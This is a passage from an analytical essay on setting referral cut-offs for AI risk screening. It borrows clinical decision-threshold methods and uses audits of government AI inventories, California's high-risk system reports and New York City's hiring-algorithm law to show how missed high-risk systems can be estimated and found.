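Suppose a review takes 20 hours and missing a high-risk system is as bad as losing 1,000 hours of work. Catching the system still takes a 20-hour review, so $b$ is 1,000 − 20 = 980 hours and the threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. The organisation should accept up to 50 reviews for each high-risk system found. Hours are a crude unit for harm to people, but the rule works as long as review time and harm are measured on the same scale.

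If A and B are two cut-offs on the same questionnaire, B refers 378 systems that A lets through, and 18 of them (4.8%) are high-risk. That is above the 2% threshold, so they are worth reviewing. The 452 systems that neither cut-off refers are not worth reviewing, because only 0.4% of them are high-risk. The right figure to compare with the threshold is the 4.8% among the extra referrals. Across all of B's referrals, 18% are high-risk, and a manager with a 10% threshold who used that figure would wrongly choose B.

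Other fields use thresholds of similar size. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting computer security alerts, assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%. NICE, the UK body that publishes clinical guidelines, uses 3% for urgent cancer referrals. Its experts agreed on that figure after considering the financial costs and clinical downsides, but under Pauker and Kassirer's rule, a 3% threshold would mean that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. B's extra referrals would meet the 3% threshold but not the 9% one.

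Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the benefit. An organisation could easily make this mistake with AI. In the earlier overdiagnosis example, only 10% of the extra high-risk systems that B flags would cause serious harm. If $p$ is the 4.8% chance that a system meets the criteria for high-risk, then $b$ must be the average benefit of catching such a system, including the 90% that would have done no serious harm. If $b$ is instead the full benefit of preventing serious harm, $p$ must be about 0.5%.

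### Finding the best cut-off

A scored questionnaire has many possible cut-offs. Plotting the sensitivity of each against its false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens as the remaining high-risk systems become harder to find. According to Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the best cut-off is where the slope of the curve equals

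$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate and $p_t$ the threshold probability. With a base rate of 10% and a threshold of 2%, this is 0.18. Moving from A to B adds 18 percentage points of sensitivity and 40 points of false positives, a slope of 0.45, so the move is worthwhile. Moving from B to reviewing everything has a slope of only 0.04, so it is not.

At a base rate of 1%, the required slope rises to 2.0 and Screen A is better. Screen B becomes better at about 4.3%. At 58%, the highest European estimate, the organisation should drop the screen and review every system.

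Vickers and Elkin put the same comparison into a single number, called net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

$$\text{net benefit} = Se \cdot \pi - (1-Sp)(1-\pi) \cdot \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The formula subtracts the false positives, weighted by a factor set by the threshold, from the true positives. A net benefit of 89 per 1,000 intakes is equivalent to finding 89 high-risk systems with no false alarms. The table gives the results at a base rate of 10%, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that the only harm from a false alarm is the 20 hours spent on the review.

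| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Screen A | Screen B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 10% | 70 | 48 | 0 |
| 400 hours | 5% | 75 | 74 | 53 |
| 1,000 hours | 2% | 78 | 89 | 82 |
| 10,000 hours | 0.2% | 80 | 97 | 98 |

Screen A has the highest net benefit if a miss is as bad as losing less than about 420 hours, and B has the highest if it is as bad as losing between 420 and about 4,500. Above that, reviewing everything is best, provided there are enough reviewers. An organisation can therefore choose without an exact figure. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. It also suggests finding someone's threshold by asking how many procedures they would accept to find one case. A doctor who would do no more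 than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%.

Choosing the screen with the highest Youden index, a common measure of accuracy, can give a different answer. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so screen A scores 0.70 and screen B only 0.48. But Rousson and Zumbrunn explain that maximising this index amounts to setting the threshold equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, that treats a miss as only about nine times as bad as a false alarm. A supplier that tunes its questionnaire this way decides for its customers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, probably without telling them.

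### The cost of each extra case caught

Real reviewers make mistakes, and a wrong confirmation leads to unnecessary work on safeguards. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, moving from A to B catches 17.1 more high-risk systems. It also requires 378 more reviews, which take 7,560 hours, and produces 36 more wrong confirmations, which lead to 7,200 hours of unnecessary safeguard work at 200 hours each. Together that is 14,760 hours, or about 863 hours for each additional high-risk system caught.

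B is therefore worth using if a miss loses the organisation more than 863 hours, after subtracting the work needed to make a high-risk system safe. This is about twice the 420 hours in the simpler calculation. If the organisation instead counts the 200 hours of safeguards on each correctly confirmed system separately, the break-even point rises to 1,063 hours.

At $100 an hour, 863 hours for each extra dangerous system caught comes to about $86,000, but preventing a serious harm could cost much more. If only 10% of the extra systems would cause serious harm, B would take about 8,600 hours, or $860,000, per harm prevented, even if safeguards always worked. If only 15% of confirmed systems got the safeguards they needed, as in the earlier example, the figure would be about 57,500 hours, or $5.8 million.

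The result is much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others.

| Change to the example | Extra cases B catches | Hours per extra case |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.1 | 863 |
| B adds a one-hour middle review before the full one | 14.3 | 59 |
| Base rate is 25% | 42.8 | 302 |
| Full review takes 5 hours | 17.1 | 532 |
| Wrong confirmation costs 50 hours | 17.1 | 547 |
| B's sensitivity is really 0.90 | 9.5 | 1,537 |
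| B's reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.85 | 7.3 | 2,022 |
| Base rate is 1% | 1.7 | 9,284 |
| B's reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.75 | −2.5 | B catches fewer |

The last row is the overload case described earlier. B's overworked reviewers apply a stricter standard, which saves perhaps 700 hours on wrong confirmations, but B still uses 7,560 more hours of review and catches fewer real risks.

B misses more systems in that situation, so the more harmful a miss is, the stronger the case against B. Someone who thinks a missed system would be a catastrophe should therefore be especially worried about overloading the reviewers. The only exception is if the systems that B catches are much more dangerous than the ones its tired reviewers let through, which is unlikely when B's extra referrals are the ones with the least worrying answers.

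### Arguments for a very sensitive first stage

The best argument for B is that some harms are irreversible. If a reviewer delays a harmless scheduling tool, the team can still launch it next month, but someone police wrongly detain because of an unreviewed system can't get that time back. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) defends early regulation partly as a way to prevent irreparable consequences before they spread. It cites thalidomide, which left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities.

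*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the harm from waiting can multiply, whereas the burden of early safeguards often only adds up. This argument is plausible for software that many departments copy or that feeds its results into other systems. If one faulty eligibility tool becomes the template for ten more, a 20-hour review of the first would have prevented all eleven faults. The argument is less convincing for a tool that one team uses and can switch off.

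The organisation spends its own time on needless reviews, while job applicants, patients or benefit claimants suffer most of the harm from a missed system and usually have no say in the cut-off. Suppose a miss takes up 500 hours of the organisation's time and does harm equivalent to 4,500 hours to the people affected. The organisation will choose Screen A if it counts only its own hours, because 500 is less than 863, but Screen B if it also counts the harm to others.

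An organisation shouldn't decide on its own how serious a miss is. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, similar to the expert process behind aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, and says no major jurisdiction has done this yet. Until one does, an organisation could at least ask some of the people its systems affect how many needless reviews they would accept to avoid one miss.

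### Arguments against it

Critics of precaution reply that safeguards also harm people. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) accuses some policymakers of a "free lunch" fallacy, meaning that they propose rules without counting the harm the rules do. Its example is a Chinese standard for generative AI that it considers unattainably high. Companies respond by making their chatbots refuse more questions, so users don't get answers they wanted.

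An intake screen does similar harm by delaying harmless systems. Suppose each of the 360 additional harmless systems that B refers would save its users a total of two hours per working day, and each review delays the launch by ten working days. The users lose 7,200 hours, which raises the total hours per extra case from 863 to about 1,284. The delay may also harm some of the people the screen is supposed to protect. For example, if a delayed tool would have found urgent benefit claims sooner, those claimants wait longer for help.

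A screen that is usually wrong can also lose people's trust. Project teams may come to see the form as an obstacle and give more of the misleading answers discussed earlier. Enough of those answers would cancel B's advantage over A.

A broader objection is that regulators should wait until they know more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends a duty to regulate AI, describes critics who think the danger is neither imminent nor likely and want to postpone rules aimed at it. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a referral. A review is one way an organisation learns more, so it makes little sense to postpone a 20-hour review until there is better evidence. The objection is stronger when reviews take months, because a long enough delay has much the same effect as a ban.

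On balance, the arguments favour B where a miss could cause irreversible harm to people outside the organisation, but count against it for internal tools whose errors are easy to fix. Neither side's arguments justify using the same cut-off for both.

### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

Supporters of precaution often say that uncertainty itself is a reason to choose the more sensitive screen. Whether this is right depends on how someone makes decisions under uncertainty.

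Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, calculate how harmful undertreatment would have to be, relative to overtreatment, to justify treating a patient. This avoids having to estimate the actual harms first. If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment is worthwhile only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as treating a healthy one. They discuss a woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if undertreatment were at least 16 times as bad as overtreatment. After considering health, public health and money separately, they conclude that she should wait.

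Among the 378 extra systems that B refers, there are 20 needless reviews for each miss avoided. A committee that can't agree on how many hours of needless review would be as bad as one miss may still agree that missing a parole tool is more than 20 times as bad as a needless review, and that missing a tool for booking meeting rooms is not.

Another approach, minimax regret, is to choose the option that would lose the organisation the least if it turned out to be the wrong one. Suppose a miss could lose the organisation anywhere from 200 to 5,000 hours. Choosing B wastes 11,340 hours if the true figure is 200, and choosing A wastes 70,740 if it is 5,000. The rule therefore selects B, as it will whenever the midpoint of the range is above 863 hours. But the answer depends heavily on the upper limit, and someone can always imagine a worse disaster. An organisation that uses this rule should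 require a specific account of how the proposed system could cause the worst case.

Unforeseen harms are harder to include. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) shows when they justify choosing the safer option. Roughly, the weight given to unforeseen outcomes, multiplied by the loss they would cause, must exceed the riskier option's advantage in foreseeable outcomes.

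Suppose the foreseeable harm from a miss is equivalent to only 500 hours. B's extra finds are then worth 8,550 hours but require 14,760, a shortfall of 6,210. If B's extra reviews had a 1% chance of preventing an unforeseen disaster equivalent to a million hours, that would add 10,000 hours of expected benefit and make B worthwhile. A 0.1% chance would add only 1,000, not enough to cover the shortfall. Nobody can measure a probability like this, but the calculation shows roughly how high a supporter of B has to believe it is.

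The argument also assumes that most surprises come from launching systems without review. Reviews can cause surprises too, such as employees turning to unapproved tools. And a review prevents a surprise only if the reviewers can detect the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with one that does so half as often. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the odds that it is the worse of the two fall by only 23%. For a harm that rare, sending more systems to a review based on such tests would achieve very little.

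### Setting the cut-off in practice

NICE recommends referring children even when their risk is below its 3% threshold, and it does not apply the threshold to tests that a family doctor can readily do, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. Both exceptions follow from the threshold formula, which gives a low threshold when a miss would be especially harmful or a test is cheap.

An organisation can set different cut-offs for different harms in the same way. The costs below are illustrative, and each cut-off assumes a 20-hour review.

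| Harm if the screen misses the system | Cost of a miss | Refer if the chance of high risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions that users can ignore | 200 hours | 10% |
| Lost pay or benefits that people can recover on appeal | 2,000 hours | 1% |
| Serious injury or wrongful detention | 20,000 hours | 0.1% |

No questionnaire can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% one. For the most serious harms, it is more practical to use the short list of severe answers suggested earlier, which might include that a system can control medical equipment or recommend detaining someone. Similarly, NICE leaves most risk factors out of its referral advice but includes asbestos exposure, because exposed people have a much higher risk of mesothelioma, a cancer. If five questions about such severe harms added 30 referrals a year, reviewing them would take 600 hours, less time than Screen B requires for one extra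 case.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer also described an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat the patient without further testing. In the running example, if a miss takes up 1,000 hours and a needless label takes up 200, the upper threshold is about a 70% probability that the system is high-risk. If reviewers have confirmed nine out of ten systems of a certain kind as high-risk, the organisation can treat the next one as high-risk from the start. The reviewers can then spend their time choosing safeguards instead of debating the label.

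Reviewer capacity often limits how far an organisation can lower its cut-off. England's bowel cancer screening programme has this problem. It sends people a home test that measures blood in their stool, and offers further tests, usually a colonoscopy, to those above a cut-off. It is lowering the cut-off from 120 micrograms of blood protein per gram to 80. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), this will produce 36% more positive results each year and find an estimated 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps.

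According to Cancer Research UK, the committee considers 20 the best cut-off but wants the programme to move to it gradually because of the demands on colonoscopy and laboratory services. In 2023 there were 88,368 positive tests at a cut-off of 120, and there would have been 120,693 at 80 and 342,288 at 20 (Whyte and Sun, 2025, *Model Health and Resource Consequences*). Going straight to 20 would have almost quadrupled the number of people needing follow-up.

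England has handled this limit in ways that an AI team could copy. It is phasing in the change until March 2028 so that screening centres have time to recruit staff. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), eight services tried the lower cut-off before the national roll-out. The government also asked Whyte and Sun to model six cut-offs, so officials could see what each would require and what it would find.

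An AI team with time for only 170 full reviews could likewise tell its managers, "With our current staff, we expect to miss about 24 high-risk systems a year. Five more reviewers would reduce that to about seven." If the managers decline to hire anyone, they have accepted about 17 more misses a year and should sign a record of that decision. Otherwise the team may quietly raise the cut-off until the queue disappears, and the managers will never learn that their staffing decision meant accepting more misses.

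Having more reviewers doesn't always justify a lower cut-off. *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test* found that England should use extra colonoscopy capacity first to screen people from a younger age, and only then to lower the cut-off. An AI team with time to spare might similarly begin with projects that currently skip the intake form, if more than 4.8% of them are likely to be high-risk.

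## Finding the high-risk systems that the screen missed

To choose a cut-off, an organisation needs to know how many high-risk systems the screen misses, and it cannot know this if it reviews only the systems the screen refers. If it calculates sensitivity from those systems alone, both screens score 100%, with Screen A flagging 80 of 80 high-risk systems and Screen B flagging 98 of 98. A screen that flagged one high-risk system a year and missed 99 would also score 100%. Epidemiologists call this error *verification bias*.

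Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found verification bias in 54% of them. Doctors usually examine some patients who test negative, but too few to represent the rest.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan seems to have a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60).

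Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that applies the cancer rate found in each group's biopsies to the whole group. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one eighth). The corrected sensitivity is 57% (67 of 117), and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan is poor at finding cancer and good at identifying healthy people, the reverse of what the biopsies alone suggested.

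### Auditing the systems that the screen let through

An organisation can apply the same correction to an intake screen. It picks unflagged systems at random, reviews them as thoroughly as referrals, and scales up the result. If the screen flagged $h$ high-risk systems and left $N$ systems unflagged, and auditors find $m$ high-risk systems in a sample of $n$, the estimated sensitivity is

$$Se = \frac{h}{h + N \cdot m/n}.$$

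Screen A leaves 830 systems unflagged, and 20 of them (2.4%) are high-risk. If auditors examine 100 of the unflagged systems and find two that are high-risk, they will estimate 16.6 misses and a sensitivity of 83%, close to the true 80%. But another sample of 100 could easily contain none or four, which would give a sensitivity estimate of 100% or 71%.

Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction is unreliable when the sample contains very few misses. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One additional false negative among its 435 participants would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

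The problem is worse for Screen B, because only two of the 452 systems it leaves unflagged are high-risk (0.44%). A random audit of 100 has a 61% chance of finding neither. If a share $q$ of unflagged systems is high-risk, the chance that $n$ random audits find none is about $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $q$ is roughly $3/n$, so if $n$ audits find none, the upper 95% limit on $q$ is about $3/n$.

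| Audits, all finding no miss | Upper limit on the share that is high-risk | Misses that 452 systems could still contain | Screen B's sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 27 | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 14 | 88% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7 | 94% |
| 300 | 1% | 5 | 96% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2 | 98% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 audits, more than the 452 systems that B leaves unflagged in a year. The organisation needs fewer audits if it only wants to know about this year's systems, not how the form performs in general. Auditing 285 systems without finding a miss would rule out three or more misses among the 452. At 20 hours each, those audits would still take 5,700 hours, over half the time that B's referrals need.

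Audits are much better at exposing a bad screen than at confirming high sensitivity. Suppose project teams' biased answers had reduced B's sensitivity to 0.80. It would then miss 20 high-risk systems, and about 70 audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. An organisation that can afford 100 audits a year should use them to detect a failing screen, and should not advertise a sensitivity of 98% because the audits found no missed systems.

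The audit must be as thorough as the confirmatory review. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. If auditors gave A's unflagged systems only a one-hour check that caught 60% of the misses, they would expect to find 12 of the 20 misses and would estimate a sensitivity of 87%.

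Auditors who know that the screen cleared every system they review will also expect to find nothing. The organisation can avoid this by mixing unmarked audit cases into the ordinary review queue. With 100 audits and A's 170 referrals, about 30% of the cases in the queue would be high-risk, compared with 2.4% in a separate batch of audits.

### Pooling years and sampling where misses are likelier

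An organisation that does 200 audits a year can pool three years of results to reach the 600 needed for a bound of 0.5%, as long as the form, the definition of high-risk and the mix of projects stay much the same. If it rewrites the form in the second year, the pooled figure describes neither version. Pooling can also hide a recent rise in the miss rate. If there are no misses in the first 400 audits and three in the last 200, the pooled rate is 0.5% but the latest year's rate is 1.5%. Organisations that use the same form could instead pool their results within a single year.

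Auditors will find more misses if they concentrate on the systems most likely to be misclassified. These include systems that scored just below the cut-off, systems whose teams changed an answer after learning that they faced a referral, and systems that escaped the high-risk label because a person checks the output. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relies on human review to avoid high-risk labels and that this reasoning is a fallacy. The article is an opinion piece, but an audit of systems exempted for this reason would test the claim directly.

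Suppose 130 of A's 830 unflagged systems fall into these groups and contain 14 of the 20 misses. Auditing 50 systems there and 50 of the other 700 would find about six misses on average, compared with two or three in a simple random sample of 100. Each miss found in the suspicious groups represents 2.6 systems (130 divided by 50), and each miss found among the rest represents 14. If auditors find five in the first set and one in the second, the estimate is 27 misses and a sensitivity of 75%. Without the weights, the estimate from six misses in 100 audits would be 50 misses and a sensitivity of 62%.

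The weighted estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample, because finding one high-risk system among the 700 still changes it by 14. The main benefit is that the organisation finds more misses, which it can correct and learn from.

The estimate should exclude any system investigated because of a complaint. Begg and Greenes' method assumes that, apart from the screen's result, nothing related to risk affects which cases get checked. If complaints led to investigations of ten unflagged systems and five turned out to be high-risk, applying that rate to all 830 unflagged systems would give an estimate of 415 misses in an organisation that has only 100 high-risk systems.

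### Systems that nobody submitted

An audit of intake forms cannot find a system for which nobody filled in a form. This failure is separate from a missed referral, and a better questionnaire will not fix it. The organisation needs a second list of systems from a source that does not depend on project teams, such as purchase records, software licences or logs of which accounts call an AI model.

Suppose purchase records show 300 AI systems and only 240 of them have an intake form. If other systems are submitted at the same rate, the 1,000 intakes cover 80% of about 1,250 systems. If 10% of the missing 250 are high-risk, they add 25 high-risk systems, bringing the organisation's total to 125, and Screen B flags only 78% of that total.

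Putting those 250 systems through Screen A would find 20 more high-risk ones and add about 43 reviews, whereas switching from Screen A to Screen B would find 18 more and add 378 reviews. An organisation with gaps this large should therefore look for its missing systems before it makes its form more sensitive.

Purchase records leave out free tools, and they can miss AI that a supplier adds to a product the organisation already owns. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI said that suppliers may embed AI that buyers cannot verify without technical details they do not usually get. A team that does not know a system contains AI would have no reason to submit it.

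Comparing lists has revealed large gaps in the US government's public inventories. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes records that advocacy groups obtained through freedom of information litigation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) operated roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory listed only 23. Somebody at ICE had recorded the others, so they may have been reviewed internally, but the public could not know they existed.

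The same records show about 75 systems at Customs and Border Protection, 62 of them active. The agency's public page now lists roughly 60, so the gap is about 15 if inactive systems are counted and almost nothing if they aren't.

Some gaps are reporting delays. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau had 139 approved uses in August, up from 50 in its January inventory. A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. But a delay can matter to the people affected. FedScoop found that an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews went live in June 2025, but the public inventory continued to list this high-impact tool as not yet deployed until July 2026.

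Official audits have mostly examined the entries that agencies did submit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories. Two of the inventories included uses that agencies later decided were not AI. In another review from that period, GAO found that DHS did not verify its entries and that one of the two cybersecurity uses it listed was not AI.

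DHS has improved since then. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But an inventory can contain the required information about the systems it lists and still omit others. Brookings notes that some federal offices remain unsure what to report, and that the inventories exclude AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. A state audit covered by City & State (2026) found in August that New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

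### California's return of no high-risk systems

A 2023 state law requires the California Department of Technology to report each year on "high-risk automated decision systems". These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about jobs, health care or criminal justice. For its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department received survey responses from 198 of 204 agencies, and none reported a high-risk system.

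At least two well-known systems should have been on the list. The corrections department had used COMPAS, which scores prisoners' risks and needs, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The employment department had a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. The survey had a response rate of 97% but missed both systems, so its sensitivity measured on these two alone was zero.

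The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June. It lists six high-risk systems in use, including both of those, along with one in development and one abandoned trial. The department attributed the change to evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly, which included meeting with agencies to ask about their systems.

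But the department's listed checks start with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Ten agencies did so at first, and six of them withdrew all their entries, seven systems in total, after reassessing them. The other 165 agencies that returned a survey reported none. They could submit a late report, but the listed checks did not include questioning them. The department therefore had a good way to remove false positives but not to find more misses.

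The department could look for missed systems by auditing a small random sample of agencies. Suppose ten of those 165 agencies have an unreported high-risk system. If the department picked 30 agencies at random and went through their software and contracts, it would have an 87% chance of including at least one of the ten. The department could also compare each year's answers with public records. For example, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office had already written about the paused benefits before the employment department reported having no high-risk systems.

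### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Each employer decides whether its software is covered by the law, so the missing reports don't show that 95% of the employers were breaking it. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties. An employer with no published report might have no such software, might consider it exempt, or might have an audit it prefers to keep private. The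 researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

An intake register has the same weakness if it records only that a system is "not high-risk". Teams should have to state what the system does and why it falls outside the definition, so that an auditor has a claim to check. A similar declaration from New York employers would let the city check a sample of those that say they are exempt.

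The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, while state auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems that the city had missed. If all 17 were real, the city caught one problem in 18.

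The state auditors took a second look, as an organisation should with the systems it has let through, and got a very different result. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so the exercise provides no evidence about employers that hadn't.

Complaints could not replace proactive checks. The city received only two in two years, and when auditors made 12 test calls to its helpline, only three reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the department had more staff, a new research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The city will learn more about compliance if the department uses some of this extra capacity to check employers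 that have published nothing.

### Learning from incidents and upgrades

Cancer screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear test and before the next one is due. Specialists can re-examine the old scan to see whether the first reader overlooked the cancer or it wasn't visible at the time. An organisation can do the same with incidents involving AI systems that its screen had cleared.

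Investigators should find out how a missed high-risk system escaped scrutiny. The team may never have submitted it, or may have answered the form incorrectly. The answers may have been right but the referral rule too lax. A reviewer may have cleared the system by mistake, or it may have changed after launch. Each cause needs a different remedy, and lowering the referral cut-off helps mainly when the rule was too lax.

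A year without known incidents is weak evidence that the screen works. Suppose each missed system has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, and the organisation hears about half of those incidents. With 20 misses, Screen A would still have a 36% chance of a year with no known incidents, and Screen B, with two misses, would have a 90% chance. Organisations also monitor flagged systems more closely and hear about more of their failures, so comparing raw incident counts between flagged and unflagged systems will make the unflagged ones look safer than they are.

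Sometimes an agency corrects a label before anyone reports harm. In July 2026, DHS upgraded a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact. The same update included several downgrades but no other upgrades. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the change "shows that this reclassification process can work". Bowman also thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling, and objected that DHS had marked an appeals process as not applicable.

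DHS gave no reason for the upgrade. The January label may have been a mistake, which would count as a miss by the original screen. Or the planned use may have changed before the tool went live on 11 June, in which case the rescreening worked. DHS had about 150 active uses without the high-impact label in January, but one upgrade does not imply a miss rate of under 1%, because nobody has said how many of the others the department re-examined.

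### What an overseer should ask for each quarter

A board or inspector general does not need dozens of indicators. Five would cover the main ways in which a high-risk system can escape.

| Quarterly measure | What should worry the overseer |
|---|---|
| Share of AI systems in purchase and access records that have an intake form | The share is falling, or project teams compiled both lists |
| Audits of unflagged systems, misses found, and the weighted estimate with its range | There were no audits, or a small sample supports a claim of near-perfect sensitivity |
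| Referrals, clearances, longest wait, and results of rechecking a random sample of clearances | Clearances rise as the queue grows |
| Labels raised, lowered and waived, with reasons | Nearly all changes reduce a team's duties, or the reasons are missing |
| Incidents, sorted by where the system escaped scrutiny | The same cause keeps recurring, or nobody investigated |

The audit result should cover the past 12 months as well as the latest quarter. An organisation that does 100 audits a year does about 25 a quarter, and with Screen A it would find no misses in more than half of quarters. An overseer who saw only the quarterly figures might praise the team one quarter and criticise it the next, even though nothing had changed.

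Waivers belong on the list because they can remove safeguards without changing a system's label. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a DHS policy updated in October 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the ban on prohibited uses. The overseer should see every waiver of a prohibition individually, since even one could matter more than a change in the totals.

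### When to screen a system again

A correct answer at intake can become wrong after launch. According to California's second report, the California Science Center withdrew a video security system from the high-risk list after confirming that its automated decision features were switched off and that it had no plans to enable them. That is a sensible reason for clearance, but it no longer holds if someone switches those features on.

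| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The system serves a new purpose or affects a new group of people | The whole intake form |
| It gains access to new data or tools, or can act without approval | The questions about data, permissions and reversibility |
| Someone enables a feature that was off at clearance | Whether the reason for clearance still holds |
| Staff stop checking each output, or have much less time to do so | Any clearance that relied on human review |
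| A pilot becomes permanent or exceeds its user limit | The whole intake form, using evidence from the pilot |
| The supplier or organisation replaces the underlying model | A saved set of test cases, then the form if the results change materially |

Model changes will probably be the most frequent trigger. The FBI builds its systems to work with different models. "We can plug and play," its chief AI officer said at a 2026 conference, according to FedScoop. This design makes it easier to change suppliers, but a new model may make different mistakes even if the system's purpose and permissions stay the same.

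Repeating the full process after every update would overwhelm the reviewers. If 1,000 systems each had two model updates a year, repeating Screen B after each update would add about 1,100 referrals a year, twice as many as it produces from new proposals. Most would be false alarms that reviewers had already cleared. Software can rerun the saved tests and alert a reviewer only when the results get worse or the system starts doing something new.

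The triggers must also apply to systems that the first screen never flagged. Unlike a cleared referral, which has a reviewer's notes on what would end the clearance, an unflagged system has only the answers on its original form. The organisation should therefore keep those answers and automatically compare them with the system's current permissions, model and number of users. Otherwise, a meeting-notes tool that later starts rating employees could remain "low-risk" in the register until somebody complains.

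## Screening frontier models before release

Screens A and B sorted 1,000 proposals a year. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are far fewer, and each can end up in thousands of products. A missed danger could therefore hurt many more people than a fault in one agency's software. But studying a model properly takes specialists, such as virologists and security researchers, who are in short supply.

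Suppose a regulator oversees 20 new models a year, five of them high-risk, and a full expert study takes 5,000 hours. On average, Screen A would refer 5.5 models for study and catch four of the five. Screen B would refer 12.4 and catch 4.9. B's extra studies would take 34,500 hours, or about $3.8 million per additional catch at $100 an hour. Studying all 20 models instead of using B would cost about $38 million per additional catch. That would still be worth paying if a miss could do a billion dollars of damage, and the threshold formula would then justify studying any model with more than a 0.05% chance of being high-risk.

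Staffing limits how many models experts can study, because twenty studies need 100,000 hours, or about 67 full-time reviewers. A first stage is therefore still useful, mainly for deciding which models the experts study first and how deeply. But nobody will be able to measure its sensitivity well. Even if a screen caught all five high-risk models in a year, that would show with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity was above 55%.

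### Training compute as a first filter

Governments have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the first filter. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

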